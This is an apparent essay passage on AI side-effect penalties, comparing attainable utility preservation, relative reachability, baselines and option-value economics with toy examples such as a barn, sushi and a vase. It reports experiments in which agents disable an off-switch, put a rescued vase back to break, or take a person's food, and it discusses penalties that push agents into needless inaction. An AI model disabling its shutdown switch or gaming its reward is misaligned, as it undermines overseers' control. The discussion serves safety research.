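*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes how lifting a finger could change the history of the world. The tiny disturbance may eventually change the weather, which may delay a couple by a few seconds, so that they conceive a genetically different child and history unfolds differently from then on. An agent that tried to avoid such differences could never lift a finger. Keeping its finger still wouldn't obviously be safer, since that also leads to one history and excludes the others.

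Naiff and Goel reply that the agent should count only effects it can predict. This works for lifting the finger, because the agent has no idea whether doing so makes a storm more or less likely. Its forecast is the same either way, so the penalty is close to zero.

Ignoring unpredictable effects doesn't always help, because some remote effects are predictable. Naiff and Goel take an example from earlier work in which an AI system calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be a trivial change by comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that someone has to specify which changes matter to people.

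AUP avoids part of this problem by measuring only what the agent could still achieve. A shift in Neptune's orbit doesn't affect a factory robot's ability to stack pallets, so it adds nothing to the penalty, but for the same reason the penalty also leaves out pollution in a river the robot will never visit.

### Whether such an agent could do anything useful

Turner's 2018 version was stricter than the one he and his colleagues tested a year later. The agent measured impact in units, each equal to the impact of switching on a hypothetical device that used a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. It had a budget of a set number of units for a long period, perhaps a century, and it scored any plan that went over the budget lower than doing nothing.

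Turner argued that if an action changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. This assumes that the other goals include every goal a computer could evaluate. He took it to mean that no clever plan can advance the agent's goal while leaving everything else unchanged. Rohin Shah, who had questioned whether any measure of such side effects could ignore human values, took it to mean that penalizing them pushes the agent towards inaction. Both readings seem right, since a penalty on every useful action does discourage acting, but the result doesn't establish how large the penalty is.

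Shah's main criticism was that it wasn't clear such an agent could do anything useful. Turner's list of requirements for a good measure didn't include usefulness. Shah observed that giving every action except doing nothing a penalty of 1.01, just above what the budget allows, would meet every requirement except that the measure should correspond to a natural concept. Nobody would want such a penalty, because the agent would never act.

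He also described how the real penalty might have the same effect. Suppose people are used to the paperclip device, but anything else the agent does makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Being switched off would prevent it from achieving any goal, so even a small change in that probability affects every goal on the list. To use invented numbers, suppose the unit is 0.0001 and each goal is worth 1 to an agent that stays on. An action that raises the chance of being switched off by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the value of every goal by 0.001, or ten units. An agent with a budget of one unit couldn't take that action, even if it were only mildly unusual.

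Turner agreed that this might happen and had noted the possibility himself, but he wasn't sure it was a defect. The more people approve of an action, the less it affects the chance that they will switch the agent off, so the agent would lean towards actions they approve of. He said the effect could also be too restrictive, but that he didn't know yet. So far he had aimed to make sure the agent did nothing bad, and he expected that easing the restrictions later wouldn't be too hard.

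Some of the precautions made the problem worse. Turner had suggested setting the unit to the smallest nonzero impact among 50 similar actions, in case the paperclip device's impact was unusually large. Shah replied that this made an idle agent much more likely, because every other action counts as more units when the unit is smaller. Turner had also proposed forbidding any action that the agent expected to enlarge the unit. Shah thought this would rule out about half of all actions by default, and Turner called that a great point.

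Turner argued that although AUP might rule out some ways of reaching a goal, nobody had yet named a goal that the agent couldn't reach in any low-impact way. Shah tentatively suggested designing a robot to care for elderly people. He expected that AUP would either prevent the agent from producing the design or also permit a catastrophe under some other goal, partly because such a design might help people build dangerous machines, but he admitted that he hadn't proved this. Turner thought it was far too early to conclude that no measure could work, since one person had spent two months on this one.

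The later experiments partly support Turner. At suitable settings, AUP agents did useful work in the small grids and in SafeLife. The 2019 version helped by no longer measuring the penalty in paperclips, which kept the penalty for small disturbances low. But Shah was worried about agents that can foresee what people will think of them, and neither test can show how such agents would behave.

### What an open option is worth

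Economists instead put a price on each open option, so that small losses don't rule out every action. If keeping an option open costs more than the option is worth, the agent should let it go.

The standard argument for preserving options comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered wilderness that could not be restored once developed, when nobody yet knew how much preserving it would be worth. Even a decision-maker who cares only about the average result, not about risk, has an extra reason to preserve the land if waiting will bring better information.

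Suppose that developing a valley now yields 10. Preserving it has a 25 percent chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth 0, so it is worth 7.5 on average. Someone who had to choose for good today would develop it. But suppose that waiting a year will reveal which value is correct. If preservation turns out to be worth 30, the owner will preserve the valley, and if it is worth 0, she will develop it for 10. Before the cost of delay, waiting is therefore worth

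0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15

Waiting beats developing now as long as the delay costs less than 5:

| Cost of delay | Develop now | Wait and learn | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

So she should wait if the delay costs 3 and develop if it costs 6, even though developing gives up a chance at 30. The last column shows what happens if the year brings no information. She then loses this reason to wait, because preservation is still worth only 7.5 on average and she will develop the valley anyway, a year late.

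The most she should give up for the delay is the chance that preservation turns out to be better, multiplied by how much better it would be: 0.25 × (30 − 10) = 5. If the chance were only 10 percent, she should give up at most 2.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, points out that this extra value of preservation differs from the value of the information to the decision as a whole. When the delay costs 3, learning raises the value of waiting from 7 to 12, a gain of 5. But it improves the owner's overall result by only 2, from 10 to 12, because without the information she wouldn't have waited. Hanemann adds that some of the conclusions change if she can choose to develop just part of the valley.

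Investors use a related idea when they decide whether to postpone a project. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) describes both as measures of how uncertainty and irreversibility affect the value of preserving an ecosystem or postponing an investment. These two goals can conflict. Building a treatment plant now may prevent permanent damage to a lake, but the money spent on it can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait until it is clear that the lake needs the plant.

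Weighing lost options by how much they matter also handles actions with unpredictable effects, such as moving a finger and thereby changing the weather. If the agent can't tell whether an action makes a good or a bad future more likely, the action has no expected loss. If the action has a small predictable loss, an ordinary benefit can outweigh it.

Someone has to know the 25 percent and the 30, but designers who can't list the goals that might matter can't put numbers on them either. In AUP, λ is a rough substitute for that knowledge. In the later game, λ equals the probability that the human reveals the true goal at each step, so it is 0 if the human never will. The penalty then disappears, as does the reason to wait when there is nothing to learn about the valley.

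Putting a price on preservation can also lead back to paralysis if the possible values are large enough. Suppose preservation had one chance in a thousand of being worth a million. The owner should accept a delay that costs almost 1,000, about a hundred times what the development would yield. Someone who can always imagine another rare and enormous benefit will keep waiting. The best response is probably Sunstein's, that delay also carries small chances of disaster. For instance, a dam in the valley might have prevented a flood.

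Sunstein himself moved towards pricing the preservation of options. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. Treating options as whole histories creates the same problem. He suggests that one more useful meaning of the word comes from the economists' idea of keeping flexibility for an uncertain future. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes a precautionary principle for irreversible harm, under which people pay a premium to freeze the status quo while they learn more. A premium can be too high to be worth paying, so this version of the principle doesn't forbid every action.

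The owner of the plot can't get that kind of insurance by waiting, because the barn falls down and two of her offers expire. By her own weights, repairing the barn would be worth 0.70 if she learned nothing more about her tastes before choosing a use, and 0.91 if she learned what she wanted. Waiting would be worth 0.63 and 0.71 in the same two cases. What she learns next year is therefore worth 0.21 to her if she repairs the barn and only 0.08 if she waits, so on this plot repairing the barn preserves more useful flexibility than waiting does.

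## How option preservation can favour an arbitrary baseline

The owner's weights favour repairing the barn, but an assistant with an AUP penalty might wait because doing nothing isn't penalised. A graded penalty avoids paralysis but needs a baseline from which to measure losses. An agent that sticks to the baseline incurs no penalty, even if options disappear as a result. If nobody had a good reason for choosing that baseline, the result is *arbitrary conservatism*, in which the agent protects a state or course of events only because its designers happened to compare everything with it.

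### Three baselines

The penalty that Krakovna and colleagues use at each step t depends on how the options in the actual state differ from those in a baseline state, written s′ₜ. Researchers have mostly used three baseline states:

- *Starting state:* s′ₜ is s₀, the state in which the agent began.
- *Inaction:* s′ₜ is the state the world would be in at step t if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
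- *Stepwise inaction:* s′ₜ is the state the world would be in at step t if the agent had acted as it really did until step t − 1 and then done nothing for one step.

Suppose a robot enters a room where a candle is burning, moves a chair at step 3, and is now at step 10. In the starting-state baseline, the candle is tall and the chair is in its old place. The inaction baseline differs only in that the candle is short. In the stepwise baseline, the candle is short and the chair is where the robot put it. The starting-state baseline can therefore give the robot a reason to blow out the candle, and the inaction baseline can give it a reason to put the chair back.

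### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid to test for each of these faults. They used the same agent, tuning and scoring as in their Box experiment, so a score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one. They combined each baseline with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, and counted either only losses or all changes. They ran unreachability and relative reachability with and without discounting.

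In the Sushi environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one cell after each of the agent's actions, and a person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent can push the dish off the belt on its way to the goal without losing any time. With the starting state as the baseline, agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0. They pushed the dish off because the person would otherwise have eaten the sushi and removed options that were open at the start. With either inaction baseline, the agents scored close to 1. They left the dish alone because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

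Unreachability did no harm here even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent can never restore the starting state in this grid, so the penalty is 1 whatever it does. Turner and colleagues found the same fault with AUP in their pallet grid, where an agent using the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet from reaching the person.

In the Vase environment, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Agents that used discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline rescued the vase, collected the points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

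The agent has a reason to put the vase back because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. Suppose the rescue earns 50 points and the penalty is 1 point per step. An agent that rescues the vase at step 2 and then stands still loses 18 points over 18 steps and ends with 32. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 5, it loses only 3 points and ends with 47.

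A penalty for lost options applies even to an intact vase because of discounting. An agent with an intact vase needs a few extra steps to reach the states in which the vase is broken, so those states count as slightly less reachable. Without discounting, agents that counted only losses left the vase safe, since they could still break it later, while agents that counted all change still put it back.

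For discounted relative reachability with losses only, the results were:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the food away | keeps the vase safe |
| Inaction | leaves the food alone | puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the food alone | keeps the vase safe |

### When the agent should undo what it did

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed damage because it starts afresh after every action, so it is not the clear winner it appears to be. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step and will break even if the agent does nothing. The usual remedy is to look further ahead, as the planning version of AUP did in the off-switch grid. The agent is then penalised for the broken vase when it lets go.

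The remedy doesn't give the agent a reason to prevent damage it has already been penalised for. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, a broken vase is the default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. The original inaction baseline still compares the outcome with a house where the door stayed shut, so the agent has a reason to close it.

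Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to the inaction baseline, and in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna said she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good idea. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, partly because it never penalises inaction.

Going back also reintroduces the problem of the agent that rescues a vase and then breaks it. Krakovna now attributes this behaviour to the reward used in that test. If the agent earned points for every step in which the vase was intact, it would have no reason to break it. Her host, Daniel Filan, asked how this would work for an agent that finds a cure for cancer, since the designers would have to include all the good consequences of a cure in the reward. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no good answer.

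Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that a large reward for finished tasks could outweigh the penalty for other damage and would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown so it could keep collecting the reward. They suggest letting the agent undo what it did on the way to its goal, such as opening the door, but not what follows from reaching the goal, such as the vase being safe. This seems right, but it requires someone to work out which effects are consequences of the task.

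### Whether gains should count

Separately from the baseline, designers have to choose whether to penalise only losses or all change. The main argument for covering all change is still about shutdown. If a robot is about to be switched off, disabling the switch raises the attainable value of staying on from 0 to 250 in Turner's example, and a penalty for losses alone would not count that gain. A penalty for all change also gives the robot no reason to switch itself off when nobody else would, because that would be a large change too.

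Krakovna and colleagues found this pattern in the off-switch grid. With the inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty counted all changes. With the starting-state baseline, all their agents left the switch alone, but Turner's agent disabled it with the same baseline. Tuning may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β, and Turner's agent would also have left the switch alone with λ above 1.

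A penalty on all change also discourages improvements. AUP, for example, penalized repairing the barn because the repair helped visitors. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent running a chemical plant discovers how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, and the penalty gives it a reason not to do so.

The shutdown argument also depends on the default being what people want. Suppose a fire will destroy the robot and the factory unless the robot puts it out. Putting it out also changes the attainable value from 0 to 250, so the same formula discourages it, even though the robot should accept shutdown but prevent the fire from destroying the factory.

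### The plot of land with different baselines

With equal weights, the owner can get almost any ranking of her three actions by changing what she compares them with. The plot involves a single decision, so inaction and stepwise inaction both mean waiting. The table counts the uses that each action loses or changes relative to the baseline:

| Baseline | What counts | Plough | Repair | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
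| The present, with all five uses open | losses | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Waiting | losses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waiting | all change | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repairing | losses | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ploughing | losses | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Ploughing loses the least when the baseline is the set of uses available now. If the baseline is instead the set of uses that would remain after waiting, waiting loses nothing and each of the other actions loses one use. Waiting also gives up the museum, the barley and the oats, but those losses don't count against it because they happen by default.

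The last two rows are plausible. If the previous owner had signed a contract with builders that runs unless somebody cancels it, doing nothing would mean repairing the barn. A similar contract with a farmer would make ploughing the default. In each case, the default gets no penalty because it is compared with itself.

For the same reason, better weights don't remove waiting's advantage. An assistant that knew exactly what the owner wants would still need some other reward to choose repairing. With her real weights, repairing is worth 0.91 and waiting 0.71. But compared with waiting, repairing loses 0.08 on food and gets no credit for the 0.28 it gains on visitors, so it has a penalty of 0.08 while waiting has none. If gains are penalised as well as losses, the penalty rises to 0.36.

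If gains could cancel losses, the baseline would stop mattering for a choice like this. Each action's penalty would be the baseline's value minus the action's value, so changing the baseline would change all three penalties by the same amount. Repairing would always be 0.20 ahead of waiting.

Unfortunately, that agent would also take people's food. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues ran the sushi test again with an agent that earned extra reward for the future tasks it could still do. Without a baseline, it took the sushi off the belt once in every episode. They then gave it credit for a future task only up to the level that an agent which had done nothing could reach, and it never touched the dish. (An approximate version, which used a neural network, went from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05.)

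The barn and the sushi are the same case under this formula, because in both something will soon disappear and the agent could save it. The change that makes the agent leave a person's lunch alone also removes any credit it would get for saving the museum.

Krakovna and colleagues build this into their definition of interference. A side-effects reward creates an incentive to interfere if an agent with no task could earn more of that reward by departing from the default than by following it. An assistant that repaired the barn unasked, for the sake of future options, would be interfering. They grant that the default can have bad outcomes, but they don't count these as side effects because the agent doesn't cause them.

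This is a reasonable account of blame. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a similar and common definition of harm, in which a decision harms someone if and only if she would have been better off without it. But an owner choosing among three actions wants to know which is best, and if the barn falls down, it hardly helps her that the assistant was not to blame.

### Who arranged the world

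Turner and colleagues offer a better defence by pointing out that each baseline reflects an assumption about what sets up the world to suit people. Choosing the starting state means assuming that somebody has already arranged things well. Choosing inaction means assuming that processes already under way will do so, as when the belt brings a customer his lunch. Choosing stepwise inaction means assuming that people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

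*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns the first assumption into a method for learning what people want. In its example, a robot arrives in a room with an unbroken vase in the middle. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

As an invented example, suppose a careless Alice breaks the vase on one crossing in five and a careful Alice never does. If she were careless, the vase would survive ten crossings with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A robot that began with even odds and finds the vase intact after ten crossings should be about 90 percent confident that she is careful.

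The actual method considers many possible reward functions, each with its own weights θ on features such as broken vases. The robot assumes that Alice usually, but not always, picks good actions. The probability of the observed state s₀ is then

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where the sum covers every past course of events τ that ends in s₀. The robot looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, with a mild preference for small weights. It then acts on a combination of this inferred reward and the one its designers specified.

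Shah and colleagues compared the method with a penalty for any change from the starting features, and with undiscounted relative reachability using an inaction baseline. The table shows which agents behaved as intended:

| Test | Any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go around a vase | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | no | yes | yes |
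| Go on picking apples for Alice's basket | no | no | yes |
| Put a battery in the train, though the stated reward omits it | no | no | yes |
| Go around a vase that Alice never passed | yes | yes | no |

The agent that penalized any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The agent that inferred Alice's preferences did much better where she wanted something to change. Both penalties treated using up a battery as damage, but this agent saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, and worked out that she wanted the train to run.

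In the last test, Alice's route never took her near the vase, so the robot could learn nothing from finding it intact, and walked into it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because she might have had a chance to break it. These were toy worlds, and the researchers had to supply the features and the rules for how the worlds changed.

The idea also has support beyond household robots. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, list three reasons why what would happen without an agent reveals something about what people want. People have already improved the present state, they will keep improving it, and evolution has adapted them to their surroundings. The third reason covers a case that Shah and colleagues acknowledge their method misses. Their method wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere,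 because nobody put it there.

Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance beneficial if events go better than they would have without the agent, and detrimental if they go worse. This baseline doesn't favour inaction in the way the penalties do, because Marklund and colleagues measure value by what people want and give an agent full credit for exceeding the baseline. An assistant that repaired the barn would be beneficial by their standard.

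### When the status quo is bad

These defences give a good reason for caution in a tidy room. But suppose the sushi is poisoned. The grid, the belt and the number of reachable states stay the same, yet the starting-state baseline now makes the agent save the person, while the inaction baselines make it stand by. The original test therefore shows only which baseline works when the food is safe to eat.

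Shah's method could do better here if the robot had seen how carefully people throw out spoiled fish. It would do worse where people have had no power to change their surroundings. In a building with steps at every entrance, a robot that assumes people could have added a ramp will infer that they don't want one, but anyone who uses a wheelchair may never have had a say. On the plot of land, the leaking roof might suggest that nobody cares about the barn, when the last owner couldn't afford a roofer. Even if he didn't care, the plot now belongs to someone else.

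Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred reward is very likely to give the starting state the highest score, because the method assumes that Alice was aiming for something like it. On its own, this reward will therefore often lead the robot to do nothing. When the inferred reward conflicts with what the designers asked for, they suggest that the robot might tell Alice and ask her what to do.

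Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if the agent driving it stops acting. Using the initial state as the baseline doesn't help if the agent took over from a human while the car was moving. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, the default is always a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling it. They would prefer a default such as following the road, but it is hard to define one that works for every task.

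Outside a small grid, it may not be clear what doing nothing means, as Krakovna said on AXRP. Her 2020 paper takes the default as given and leaves the question of how to choose it to later work. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing impact measures need the state of the world to be observable, which makes them hard to apply to agents in complex, open-ended surroundings. Somebody has to decide what the world would look like without the agent, and the contracts with the builders and the farmer show how much can depend on that decision.

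### Acting only where all the weights agree

An agent could try to avoid both a baseline and a single set of weights by relying only on comparisons that come out the same under all *admissible* weights, those someone could reasonably hold. This is attractive when people disagree about what matters or the agent can't find out.

How much the method can rank depends on which weights are allowed. If the owner allows any weights on her five uses, the method gives the same ranking as inclusion. One option set is at least as good as another under every weighting only if it includes the other, because otherwise all the weight could go on an option it lacks. None of her three sets includes another, so the method cannot rank them.

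It does better with weights on the three goals. As before, waiting is at least as good as ploughing whatever the weights, but repairing beats waiting only if visitors get more than twice as much weight as food. Ploughing beats repairing by 0.9 to 0.1 if only food matters, but loses if only visitors matter.

A narrower range of weights can settle more cases. If the owner says that visitors deserve at least half the weight and food at most a fifth, repairing beats waiting throughout the range. If food might deserve three tenths, the range no longer settles the choice, because waiting scores 0.77 and repairing 0.73 when visitors get half the weight and food gets three tenths. So the method can work with rough information about values, but it needs some. The more uncertain the agent is about what people want, the more cases the method leaves undecided.

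Something still has to happen to the barn this year. The obvious rule is to keep to the default unless another action is better under every admissible weighting. If all weights on the three goals are admissible, the assistant then behaves as follows:

| What happens by default | What the assistant does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the plot | waits | repairing is worse if only food matters |
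| The builders repair the barn | lets them | waiting is worse if only visitors matter |
| The farmer ploughs | stops him and waits | waiting is never worse, and usually better |

The method rules out ploughing, even when ploughing is the default. But whether the owner gets a barn depends entirely on whether someone signed a contract with the builders, even though her goals are the same in every row. The bias of the inaction baseline remains, but only in cases that the weights do not settle.

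It also gives a veto to whoever prefers the default. If nobody has hired the builders, the brother who cares only about food can stop the repairs by insisting that his weighting is admissible, but if somebody has already hired them, he can stop the repairs only if his sister gives up her weighting. The assistant can't wait for them to agree, because the barn won't survive the winter.

Asking is often the better response to an open case. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, rather than a reason to hold back. Here, one answer about visitors and food would be enough.

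If nobody answers in time, the assistant can still treat waiting as one action among three and, for example, choose the action with the smallest possible shortfall from the best available. Waiting falls short by at most 0.4, which happens if only visitors matter, while repairing can fall short by 0.8 and ploughing by 0.9. The assistant would therefore wait, but only because of how waiting is rated. If the wetland attracted hardly any visitors and rated only 0.1 for them, waiting could fall short by 0.9 and the assistant would repair the barn. This rule requires the ratings for food and visitors to be on a common scale, so the owner still has to say how much a good harvest is worth compared with school trips.
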